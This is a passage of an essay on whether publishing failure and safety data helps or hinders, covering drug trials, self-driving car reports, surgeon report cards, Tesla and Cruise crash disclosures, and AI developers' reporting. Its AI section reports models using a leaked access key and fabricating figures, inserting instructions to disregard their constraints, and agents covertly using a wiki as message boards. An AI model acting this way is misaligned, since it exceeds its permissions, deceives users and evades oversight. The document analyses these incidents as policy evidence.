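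*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that share prices fall less after an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk involved. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of publishing failure data, because a company can warn investors that its AI might make errors without publishing data on actual errors.

### Learning from rivals' failures

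The best evidence on innovation comes from drug trials, where a company can lose years and large sums on an idea that a rival has already found not to work. Krieger (*Trials and Terminations*, 2021) examined drugs in Phase 2 trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase 2 is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Companies became more than twice as likely to drop their own drug after the failure of a rival's drug that used the same technology for the same disease. If the rival's drug used the same technology for a different disease, the increase was 18%. A failure in the same disease with a different technology made no difference on average.

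Companies reacted most to the failures that revealed most about their own drugs, so they were not simply frightened by bad news. Krieger calculates that without this learning, companies would have run 3.7% more Phase 2 trials, measured in quarters of a year, and that the learning redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. The calculation is rough, and some of the abandoned drugs might have worked. But fewer trials can mean less waste and fewer patients taking a drug that will not help them.

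The chance to learn from a rival can also encourage a company to start a trial. For example, suppose a trial costs $50 million, half at the start and half midway. The drug has a 30% chance of working and would be worth $200 million if it did. On average, the company gains 0.3 × $200 million − $50 million = $10 million.

Now suppose a rival with a similar drug, equally likely to succeed or fail, publishes its result midway through the company's trial. The company's chance of success would fall to 10% if the rival failed and rise to 50% if the rival succeeded. After a failure the company should stop, because spending another $25 million would bring in only $20 million on average. The trial's expected gain is now −25 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 200 − 25) = $12.5 million, so the company has more reason to begin. The example leaves out the sales the company would lose to a successful rival, which Krieger's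 model includes.

However, the company could do better still by waiting. If it starts only after the rival reports a success, its expected gain is 0.5 × (0.5 × 200 − 50) = $25 million, minus the cost of the delay. If the rival makes the same calculation, neither company will want to go first.

Krieger thought that patents, long development times and expensive trials left drug companies "very little incentive to wait and see how competitors fare". *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that companies do wait. The paper examines a US rule that took effect in 2017 and required companies to publish trial results on time, even for drugs that never won approval.

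| Company-sponsored trials | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 trials with results public within two years | 68% | 78% |
| Unsuccessful Phase 2 trials with results public within two years | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a Phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial of the same drug within a year | Nearly 70% | Under 50% |
| Active sites in Phase 2 cancer trials after two years | About 8 | Under 4 |

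Comparing before and after can't rule out other causes, such as rising costs, but trials without an industry sponsor provide a useful check. The share of them published within two years rose from around 20% to around 60%, yet they slowed much less, if at all. Cunningham and colleagues also found that after 2017, companies ran their cancer trials at fewer sites when more trials of related drugs had finished but not yet reported results, as one would expect if companies were waiting for those results. The slowdown remained when the researchers excluded data after March 2020, so the pandemic does not explain it.

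Some of the slowdown began in 2015 and 2016, before the rule took effect. Companies may have been preparing for the rule, which the government had announced in 2014, or another trend may have caused the early slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues measured the pace of trials and did not measure how many useful drugs eventually reached patients.

Even so, this is strong evidence that publishing failures can slow development. It doesn't support the misinterpretation argument, because companies wait for results that they expect to understand. Adding context might even lengthen the delay, since companies have more reason to wait for a clear account of why a drug failed than for a bare announcement. Anyone who wants to limit publication on these grounds should argue openly from companies' incentives and also consider what companies and patients would lose if failures stayed secret.

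*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined a 2007 law that required companies to publish detailed trial results. University researchers had already begun registering their trials publicly because medical journals had required it since the mid-2000s, so the law should have mattered most for diseases that companies studied and universities mostly did not. The study found that companies suspended more projects for those diseases after 2007 and started fewer new ones. Across all diseases, the likelihood of suspension rose by about 5%.

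Companies put their remaining investment to better use. Their spending followed their prospects more closely, and serious harms to patients associated with their drugs became less frequent. Hsu and colleagues made rough estimates of the effect on health. More investment in the diseases where research had grown slowly could have reduced the years of healthy life lost to those diseases by about 8.3%. For diseases where serious harms had grown slowly, they attribute a reduction of about 8.8% in those lost years to safer drugs. The two estimates cover different groups of diseases, so subtracting one from the other would not give the law's net effect.

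It is also unclear how much the 2007 law contributed. Hsu and colleagues argue that companies learned from the details of failed trials, but the law did not require results for drugs that never won approval, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Many companies also reported late or not at all. Enough information may still have come out under the law to change companies' decisions, but the 2017 rule is the better test of the effect of requiring companies to publish failures.

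None of these studies covers the FDA's rejection letters, which companies receive after they have finished their trials and applied for approval. Waiting for a rival's letter would usually take much longer than waiting for its Phase 2 results. Krieger also found that companies with drugs in the final stage of trials reacted less to rivals' failures. The letters may be more useful for avoiding common mistakes. Turow told BioSpace that many former FDA reviewers welcomed publication because they had kept giving the same advice to different applicants. Any effect on new drugs will take years to appear, since approved drugs in Cunningham and colleagues' data took about five years on average to go from first trial to approval.

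### A delay caused by a test result

Companies also delay products because they have found a fault, whether or not they publish it. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an AI model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI made the decision after internal tests, so customers or investors misreading a published failure rate cannot have caused it.

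Fear of publication might still have contributed to the delay. OpenAI publishes system cards with its models, and it may have expected to have to explain poor results to customers and journalists. If OpenAI would have shelved the model even with the results kept secret, the test result caused the whole delay. If it would have released the model in that case, the prospect of publication caused the delay, but it also kept a model that had failed its developer's own tests away from the public. A count of late or cancelled products would include both cases as slower innovation.

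OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. At that pace, AI developers probably have less reason than drug companies to wait for a rival's failures, because pausing for several months to read another company's system card could leave them a model behind.

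## How publication changes what companies test and report

The studies of mines and drug trials mostly took the published figures at face value. But a company decides which tests to run and often what counts as a failure, and it may decide differently if it expects the results to become public. Step 4 of the misinterpretation argument includes the worry that publication will lead companies to test and report less.

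The strongest version of the argument is that publishing safety data reduces what is known about safety. A company that loses customers whenever it admits a failure can stop publishing, define failure so narrowly that little qualifies, or avoid the tests that find faults. Avoiding tests does the most harm, because then the company doesn't know about the fault either and can't repair it. If confidentiality keeps companies testing, the public might be safer when the results aren't published.

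### Candid companies and silent rivals

Suppose two AI developers sell equally safe models and each earn $100 million a year. A developer that publishes its failures gains $5 million, because outside researchers help to fix them. But customers assume that a developer that publishes no failures has none. If only one developer publishes, it loses $20 million of business to the other.

| Earnings in $ million | B publishes | B stays silent |
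|---|---|---|
| A publishes | A 105, B 105 | A 85, B 120 |
| A stays silent | A 120, B 85 | A 100, B 100 |

A and B each earn $15 million more by staying silent, whatever the other does. So both stay silent and earn $100 million each, although each would earn $105 million if both published.

The customers in this example do misread the data, because they assume that a developer that publishes nothing is safe. But secrecy would make the worse result permanent. A rule requiring both developers to publish would leave both better off, because customers could then compare them.

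A rule that requires developers to publish test results, but not to run tests, can discourage testing. Suppose a test has a 50% chance of revealing a fault, early repair saves the developer $8 million, and publishing the fault costs it $20 million in lost business. If the result stays private, the test is worth $4 million on average (0.5 × 8). If the developer has to publish, it loses $6 million on average by testing (0.5 × (8 − 20)), so it will not test unless the rule also requires testing. This is the strongest argument for confidential reporting, though customers would keep using the faulty product until the developer repaired it.

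### When silence looks worse than failure

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published a nearly opposite result. Suppose five developers have failure rates of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. If none of them publishes, buyers can only assume the average, 5%, for each. The developers with rates of 1% and 3% will therefore publish. The other three average 7%, so the developer with 5% publishes too. The last two average 8%, so the developer with 7% publishes as well. Only the worst one stays silent, and buyers correctly infer that its rate is 9%.

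Companies in this model publish embarrassing figures because withholding them would look even worse. This only happens if buyers notice that figures are missing, and the customers of A and B did not notice. Publishing also has to be cheap, and buyers must be able to trust and compare the figures.

Buyers must also know that the company is withholding a result. If they think there is a 50% chance that each developer skipped the test, a silent developer may simply have no result to publish. The developers with rates of 7% and 9% can then stay silent, because buyers can't tell them apart from those that never tested. A buyer's best estimate for any silent developer is about 5.9%. A developer with bad results therefore gains from keeping buyers unsure about what it tests.

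### Easy miles and narrow definitions in California

From 2014, California required self-driving companies to publish yearly disengagement reports, but it left them a lot of freedom in what they counted. Journalists ranked the companies by these reports. Under the definition in Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*, a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control".

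On November 22, 2017, a Cruise test car was on a pedestrian crossing when the light turned red, and its driver took over and drove on. Cruise left this out of its report, telling Jalopnik that the system had not failed and that the driver had not needed to take over for immediate safety. Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up*, an opinion column, describes four more omissions from the following week. In two of them, a Cruise car stopped behind another vehicle, one a taco truck and the other a bus, and stayed there until its driver steered around it.

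None of those four incidents was dangerous, and Cruise may have applied the rule correctly. But Cruise left out at least five takeovers that outsiders had noticed, and reported only four for all of November.

An insider's account suggests a much larger gap the year before. Cruise reported six disengagements in nearly 2,300 miles in San Francisco in November 2016. A person involved in the testing said that a car normally had four or five safety-related takeovers in several dozen miles. If "several dozen" means about 50, Cruise's cars would have had around 200 such takeovers that month. This estimate relies on one unnamed person, so it is only a rough guide to how many takeovers a company's definition of a disengagement can exclude.

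Other companies also differed in what they counted, with Nvidia including disengagements at the start and end of a drive and Nissan leaving them out. 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* notes that test drivers are told to take over if they have any concern, and that there is often no real problem. A company with cautious drivers could therefore look worse than one with reckless drivers. Pressure to report fewer disengagements might also make a driver hesitate when a takeover is necessary.

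A company could also improve its figure by choosing easier roads. Suppose its cars have one disengagement per 1,000 miles in the city and one per 10,000 on the freeway. If it drives 10,000 city miles, it reports ten disengagements, or one per 1,000 miles. If it then adds 90,000 freeway miles, it reports 19 in 100,000, or about one per 5,300, which is roughly a fivefold improvement with no change to the software.

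In Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt says that companies "carefully curate demo routes" and avoid areas with cyclists and pedestrians to limit disengagements. He had earlier predicted that Cruise would take "the number one spot" in the disengagement reports.

California's self-driving car reports left out testing in other states and in simulation. In Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who defended Tesla's complaint about unequal crash reporting, called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless". He said a company could look good by registering in California and never testing there, and even better by driving "a ton of easy freeway miles" in the state and doing its real testing elsewhere.

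Waymo's opinion of the reports changed as its lead shrank. Waymo (2019) announced on its blog that its disengagement rate had halved to one per 11,017 miles, and said the reports helped the state understand "how well a self-driving car is doing its job". In 2017 its rate had been less than a quarter of Cruise's. By 2019 Waymo drove 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise 12,221, a lead of 8%, according to Claims Journal (2020). Waymo then said that the metric "does not provide relevant insights", as quoted in Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020). This criticism was right, although its timing makes Waymo look self-interested.

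Fenwick, a law firm, also argues that the reports discouraged simulation, because a company that tested mainly on computers would report few road miles and look unready. Yet Fenwick also says that Waymo simulated 20 million miles a day, so the reports did not deter every company. Vogt and Smith explain convincingly how a company could make its figures look better, but neither measured how many difficult miles companies avoided.

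California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the state dropped disengagement reports in April 2026 because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also says the old rule covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, "including precautionary or routine interventions", which is much broader than the definition companies had used. That difference would help explain why the figures were hard to compare.

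The companies had a good case against disengagement counts, and California responded by asking for different data. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because of a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably, which still leaves them some judgement. The new reports of hard braking leave less room for judgement because the California DMV proposed a numerical threshold. The car must slow by at least 3 meters per second, braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

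### Surgeons who turned away the sick

A death is much harder to exclude from a count by changing definitions than a disengagement is. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added each surgeon's. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so this was a form of contextualized disclosure.

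But a surgeon can see signs of frailty that aren't in the records, and can lower the published death rate by refusing frail patients. Suppose a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients, who each have a 2% risk of dying in surgery, and ten frail patients, who each have a 10% risk of dying with surgery and a 20% risk without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 2.8% of the patients die on average. If the surgeon refuses the frail patients, the published rate falls to 2%, but on average two of those ten die instead of one.

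Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behavior in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994, comparing trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states. After publication began, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill than they would otherwise have been, judging by their hospital stays and costs in the year before surgery. Heart attack patients as a whole, whom surgeons do not select, did not become healthier, which suggests that surgeons had become choosier about whom they operated on.

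The effects on heart attack patients depended on whether they had already been in hospital during the previous year.

| Within a year of the heart attack | Not in hospital the year before | In hospital the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | Up 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points | Little change |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | Down 0.2 points | Up about 2 points |
| Returned with another heart attack | Little change | Up about 0.4 points |
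| Died | Little change | Up 0.8 points or no clear change, depending on the assumed start date |

The rise in heart failure among sicker patients was large compared with the rate before the report cards, when only 9.4% of them had returned to hospital with it. Average hospital costs also rose by about 4%. One benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, where care may be better. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, "at least in the short run".

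Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards.

Other researchers disagree about the overall effect. Several earlier studies, mostly of New York, found dramatic improvements in care, as badly rated hospitals changed their practices and highly rated ones gained patients. Dranove and colleagues object that those studies counted only people who had surgery, whose death rate can fall just because surgeons refuse frail patients. Healthcare Economist's blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes from later work by Chen and Meinecke that public report cards lead to both patient selection and better care, while private ones lead to neither. If so, a state that kept the results secret to protect frail patients would also lose the improvement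 in care.

Misreading is at most part of the problem. Surgeons whose death rates are published have a reason to refuse frail patients even if every reader understands the rates perfectly. They may also fear that readers will mistake bad luck for bad surgery, because each surgeon operates on so few people that two or three unlucky deaths can put a good surgeon near the bottom of the list.

### What AI developers have published

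AI developers have more freedom than surgeons or carmakers over what they publish, and there were two well-known gaps in their safety reporting in spring 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March as an experimental model and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither decision could have been a reaction to the headlines about Claude Opus 4 and blackmail, because Anthropic did not publish that result until May.

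The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. Some of that fall may come from new questions and newly included companies. The index also covers much more than failures. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic, one of the rated companies, cites competition and intellectual property for withholding details on 11 of the first 18 items, all of them about training data. Those reasons concern trade secrets, so a lower score on such items would not show that developers were hiding failures from a hostile press.

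The same month, expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) complained about the safety disclosures, saying that developers neglected some important risks and that the outside reviewers they used were not truly independent.

Published safety results are even rarer in China. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

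The companies may have tested many of those models privately. An outsider cannot tell whether a company withheld a bad result or never ran the test, as in the version of Grossman and Milgrom's model where buyers do not know who has tested. An outsider also cannot tell from the count why the companies published so little. They may have feared bad publicity, had no requests from customers, or thought a minor update was not worth a separate report.

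OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 offer better evidence about the effects of publicity, though that evidence is mixed. In July, OpenAI published a candid account of an internal model that had behaved so badly that the company took it offline for a time. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that OpenAI did not share the account on its official social media feed because it worried that people would see it as "self-promotional hype". Fear of a misreading therefore affected how OpenAI published the account, but the company was worried about seeming to boast about its model's power rather than about causing the public panic that companies usually warn about.

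Then in September, outside researchers revealed a failure that OpenAI had not disclosed. Its AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the agents had used such sites as improvised message boards. The next day OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode. It wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

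On September 16, OpenAI published those standards in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports of six more incidents from the previous six months. Constantin (2026) explains in *Not solved* that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs. In one, a model couldn't find some earnings figures, used a leaked access key to look for them, and then made them up. In another, a model added unauthorized instructions to its summaries of its own work, including some telling it to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

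Some of the coverage was alarming. Tech Times UK's *AI Model Claims It Doesn't Answer to Humans and Must Be 'Freed'* (2026) used the phrase "6 Chilling Behaviors Exposed", although OpenAI had published all six itself. The Irish Times also began its headline with a striking quotation, *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026), but stated in the same headline that OpenAI had revealed the errors. The Axios headline, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), was not alarming.

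OpenAI disclosed more after the unwelcome publicity in early September. Outsiders had shown that they could find its failures without its help, which made silence riskier. OpenAI may already have been planning the framework, so the wiki story did not necessarily cause it. The September headlines came too late to have influenced what OpenAI published that month. If OpenAI now reports fewer incidents, those headlines may be one reason, but it may also have had fewer to report.

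None of these cases shows a developer withholding a safety result because of hostile coverage, though a developer that did so would be unlikely to disclose its reason.

### Voluntary and mandatory publication

Because OpenAI's framework is voluntary, its rivals can keep similar incidents to themselves and look safer, which puts OpenAI in the position of developer A. OpenAI has also signed a European Union code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting some incidents, but the deadlines don't cover incidents like the wiki episode, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

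When the law requires companies to publish safety data, as some US states now do for parts of AI safety reporting, a company is no longer penalized for being the only candid one. But companies will adjust whatever the law lets them decide. California let self-driving car companies decide which disengagements counted and which roads to drive on. When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, they defined what counted as a death but let surgeons choose their patients.

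A rule requiring AI developers to publish test results would also have to specify the tests, or developers could choose easy ones. Even then, a developer that knew the exact scenarios could train its model to pass them while it still failed in others. Independent testers such as Gray Swan avoid part of this problem because they choose the scenarios and publish the results whether or not developers are candid. But they can usually test only models they have access to, and all six of OpenAI's September incidents happened inside the company.

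Governments can require companies to report to them without requiring them to publish. Chinese law requires AI companies to report incidents, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised that requirement, yet Chinese developers published safety results for very few of their models. A Chinese research academy, CAICT, has tested domestic models and found serious risks, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the academy left the names off most of the results. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, because no one can single them out for a bad score. But a customer who learns that one of 15 models is dangerous can't tell which one to avoid.

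## What happened when the data or its context was withheld

When a company keeps a product's failure data secret, people still judge the product by whatever is public. They may think too badly of it if they see only a count of failures without context, or too well of it if they see only the company's own announcement.

### Tesla's redacted robotaxi reports

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a human safety monitor in each car. It had to report crashes to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three items in the published data: the system version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the crash narrative. Tesla claimed confidentiality for every narrative. Waymo, Zoox and the other operators published theirs, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in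 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Readers could see that a Tesla had hit something at 6 miles per hour, but not how or why.

Tesla's stated reason for keeping crash data confidential was competitive harm, not the risk that the public would misread the data. When the Washington Post sued for records of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Tesla argued that rivals could use them to work out how well each version of its software performed, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter about eight reported crashes, gives the same reason.

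Tesla came closer to the misinterpretation argument in an earlier letter, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), where it warned that "nefarious actors" could use the information to "smear Tesla's brand for the sake of notoriety". But that is one sentence in a letter mostly about competitors, and it describes malice rather than confusion. The letter also concerned different records, Tesla's answers to an audit of late crash reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) had listed more than 120 reports that Tesla might have filed late, some of them several months after the crash.

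While the crash narratives were secret, outsiders relied on the number of crashes. In February 2026 the car website Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed 14 times in about 800,000 miles, or once every 57,000 miles. That was nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers, and Electrek called it "a fundamental performance gap", according to Fortune (2026).

In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 narratives it had filed by then. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces them with their report numbers. The narratives fall into four groups.

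| What happened | Crashes | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user struck the Tesla | 8 | Four drivers hit it from behind; the others were a bus, a pedicab, a motor scooter and a car reversing the wrong way |
| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 | The car braked and steered away but still hit the dog, which ran off |
| The Tesla hit a fixed or parked object while driving itself | 6 | Two curbs, an electrical pole, a metal chain, a trailer hitch and a parked tow truck |
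| The Tesla hit a fixed object while a remote operator was driving | 2 | A metal fence and a construction barricade |

The Tesla was stationary in six of the first eight crashes. None of the 17 caused a serious injury, though one safety monitor sought medical attention after an SUV hit the car from behind.

Electrek concluded that most of the crashes "were not the fault of the autonomous system". That is true only on a generous count. Other road users struck the Tesla in 8 of the 17 crashes (47%), and adding the crash involving the dog and the two involving remote operators brings the total to 11 (65%). Remote operators are not part of the autonomous system, but Tesla runs both, and a passenger cannot choose which one is driving. Two months later, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) made the stronger claim that most of the crashes were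 "rear-endings and sideswipes by inattentive human drivers". The narratives do not support this, because even if all eight crashes fit that description, they would be less than half of the total.

Knowing which car hit the other does not always settle who was at fault. In the crash that sent the safety monitor for medical attention, the Tesla stopped to give way at a right turn, then crept forward at 2 miles per hour. The driver behind may have thought it was making the turn.

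The narratives weaken Electrek's February estimate but don't reverse it. Judging by dates and report numbers, the estimate was based on the first 14 of the 17 crashes. Another road user struck the Tesla in six of them, and one involved the dog. The Tesla hit an object in the other seven, a rate of one such crash every 114,000 miles. Fortune gives Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers as one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis would still appear to crash twice as often.

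Neither comparison is reliable, because the two sides do not count the same events. The human benchmark presumably includes collisions that somebody else caused, while the federal reports include minor contact with a curb. The safety monitors may also have prevented some crashes. The missing narratives could show who was to blame, but comparing crash rates required a benchmark that counted the same events, which Tesla did not release.

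Press accounts of the full record still differed. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* focused on the two crashes under remote operators and did not mention that other road users had caused many of the others. Engadget also wrote that robotaxis had clipped mirrors "on other vehicles", when the Teslas had hit a trailer hitch and a tow truck with their own mirrors. The context did not prevent mistakes, but anyone could now check Engadget's account, or Electrek's, against the narratives.

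Tesla continued to publish narratives for its robotaxi crashes, and not all of them have helped the company. In Houston in May 2026, a Tesla got stuck on a dead-end street, and a remote operator trying to free it drove into a tree stump. Electrek points out that without the narrative, this would look like a minor scrape by the automated system. Electrek adds that "every remote intervention that has appeared in a crash report ended in a collision". This is true by definition, because crash reports contain only crashes, though it sounds alarming. Tesla does not publish how often its remote operators take over, so their failure rate is unknown. By November, the blogger Motorhead had counted five such interventions in the crash reports (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026).

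A narrative can also correct a misleading category. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a collision with an "other fixed object" in Dallas in September 2026, after which a passenger reportedly sought medical care. According to the narrative, the car had driven over a pothole.

Tesla's reversal covered only its robotaxis. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported in September 2026 that two Teslas carrying people had been stationary in live traffic lanes, with driver assistance on, when the fatal crashes happened. Tesla had redacted the reasons, so readers can't tell whether the software stopped the cars. The same month, *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July, four of them fatal. This count, too, came without mileage or explanation, and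 Tesla's executives had complained about that kind of figure.

Tesla's secrecy therefore made its robotaxis look more at fault than the full record did. Electrek thought the release had made Tesla's safety record "look better, not worse". The claim about competitors could still be true, since a rival could learn from a narrative that also clears the car. But Tesla was still publishing robotaxi narratives four months later, so it presumably found any competitive harm tolerable.

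### Cruise and the false story about its crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. The Cruise car's software misclassified this as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop, and dragged her about 20 feet.

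Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told regulators and journalists. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, describes in unusual detail how the company tried to stop the public from misreading a failure.

Cruise was right that people were misreading the crash. The city's fire department had announced that rescuers found a woman "pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle", without mentioning the Nissan that had hit her first, and the first news articles blamed Cruise. One Cruise executive wrote to another that the company was "under siege". Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting her. It showed journalists a slowed-down version, which ended at about the moment its own car reached her.

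At that point the executives did not know about the dragging. An engineer worked it out from the car's data and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. Senior leaders knew by the end of a meeting that began at 6 a.m. and had more than 100 people present. They discussed whether to correct the company's public statement and decided against it. One participant recalled the reason as being that Cruise would "lose credibility by editing" it. The head of communications wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

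Cruise's staff kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman. They believed this when they drafted the statement, but senior members of the team now knew it was false. CNBC and ABC News both published versions of the statement that morning. After first giving the public context it lacked, Cruise was now withholding the fact that made its own car look bad.

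The worry about the press also influenced what Cruise told the government. Shortly after 1 a.m., before the dragging was known, its head of government affairs suggested starting meetings with regulators by showing a four-second clip, to "establish clear fault of human driver". Cruise did not use the clip but kept the emphasis on the Nissan. Later that morning, while preparing to meet NHTSA, a company lawyer called the Cruise car's movement after the impact the "biggest issue candidly". NHTSA had already asked whether the system could tell that someone was trapped under the car.

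In the meeting, Cruise's employees tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and waited for questions. They had agreed to rely on the video rather than describe the dragging themselves. A poor internet connection kept interrupting it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Much the same thing happened that day with the mayor's office and the California DMV. NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours. Cruise's employees said they discussed the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transportation departments.

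Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, told a Forbes reporter the missing fact, that the car had dragged the woman. The reporter asked Cruise to show the video, and Cruise chose not to reply because it expected another round of coverage. Forbes published the story on October 6.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging and that the DMV had learned of it from another agency. Cruise then halted its driving operations nationwide and recalled its software. Its chief executive and many other senior staff left, and the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened inquiries, according to Cruise.

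Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" and blamed, among other things, poor leadership and a "myopic focus" on correcting the press. It did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators, but that finding deserves some caution. The firm did not interview the regulators, and Smith (2024), the law professor, pointed out that its clients included both Cruise and General Motors, whose internal discussions do not appear in the report. In a November 2024 agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine.

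Cruise's silence about the dragging affected safety, though candor might not have saved its permits, since the DMV could have suspended them over the dragging alone. On October 3 Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided to keep them running, reportedly because the crash was so rare. Regulators who did not know about the dragging could not properly judge that decision, and Cruise's driverless cars stayed on California's streets for another three weeks.

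Cruise could have answered the false story without hiding anything. It could have truthfully said that a Nissan hit the woman first, that its own car then dragged her because of a software error, and, for context, that this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles.

### What companies said about rejected drugs

Public accounts made Tesla and Cruise look worse than they were. Before 2025, drug companies whose products the FDA rejected usually looked better than they were, because the public often had only the companies' own announcements.

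*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, BMJ, 2015) measured how much the sponsors' announcements left out. The researchers worked at the FDA, so they could read its complete response letters. They took 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013, split them into separate statements of what was wrong with each application, and looked for each statement in the company's press release.

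| What the FDA's letters contained | In the letters | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements about deficiencies | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug worked | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting higher death rates among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

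The company issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 it issued one that matched nothing in the letter.

The 14% figure exaggerates the problem somewhat. The average letter contained about 11 statements, many of them technical, and nobody would expect a press release to repeat them all. The last two rows are more serious. Another trial can delay a drug by years, so readers need to know when the FDA wants one, but 13 of the 32 companies did not mention it. A higher death rate is also important, though it could sometimes be due to chance.

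The study measured what companies disclosed, not what readers believed. But a reader who had only the press release could not have known about the deaths in six of those seven cases. Since the study did not name the drugs, readers also couldn't use it to correct their view of a particular product.

### Reanalyzing Tamiflu

Governments bought large stocks of the influenza drug Tamiflu in the 2000s, partly because they expected it to keep people out of hospital. Britain spent £424 million on it. An important source for that expectation was *Impact of oseltamivir treatment on influenza-related lower respiratory tract complications and hospitalizations* (Kaiser, Wat and colleagues, 2003), which pooled ten of Roche's trials and reported that the drug cut hospital admissions among infected patients by 59%. Only two of the ten trials had been published in full in journals, so outsiders could not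 check the result.

Roche finally released the full trial reports to the Cochrane reviewers in 2013. The resulting analysis, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but found no reduction in hospital admissions. The drug also caused vomiting in roughly one in 22 adults.

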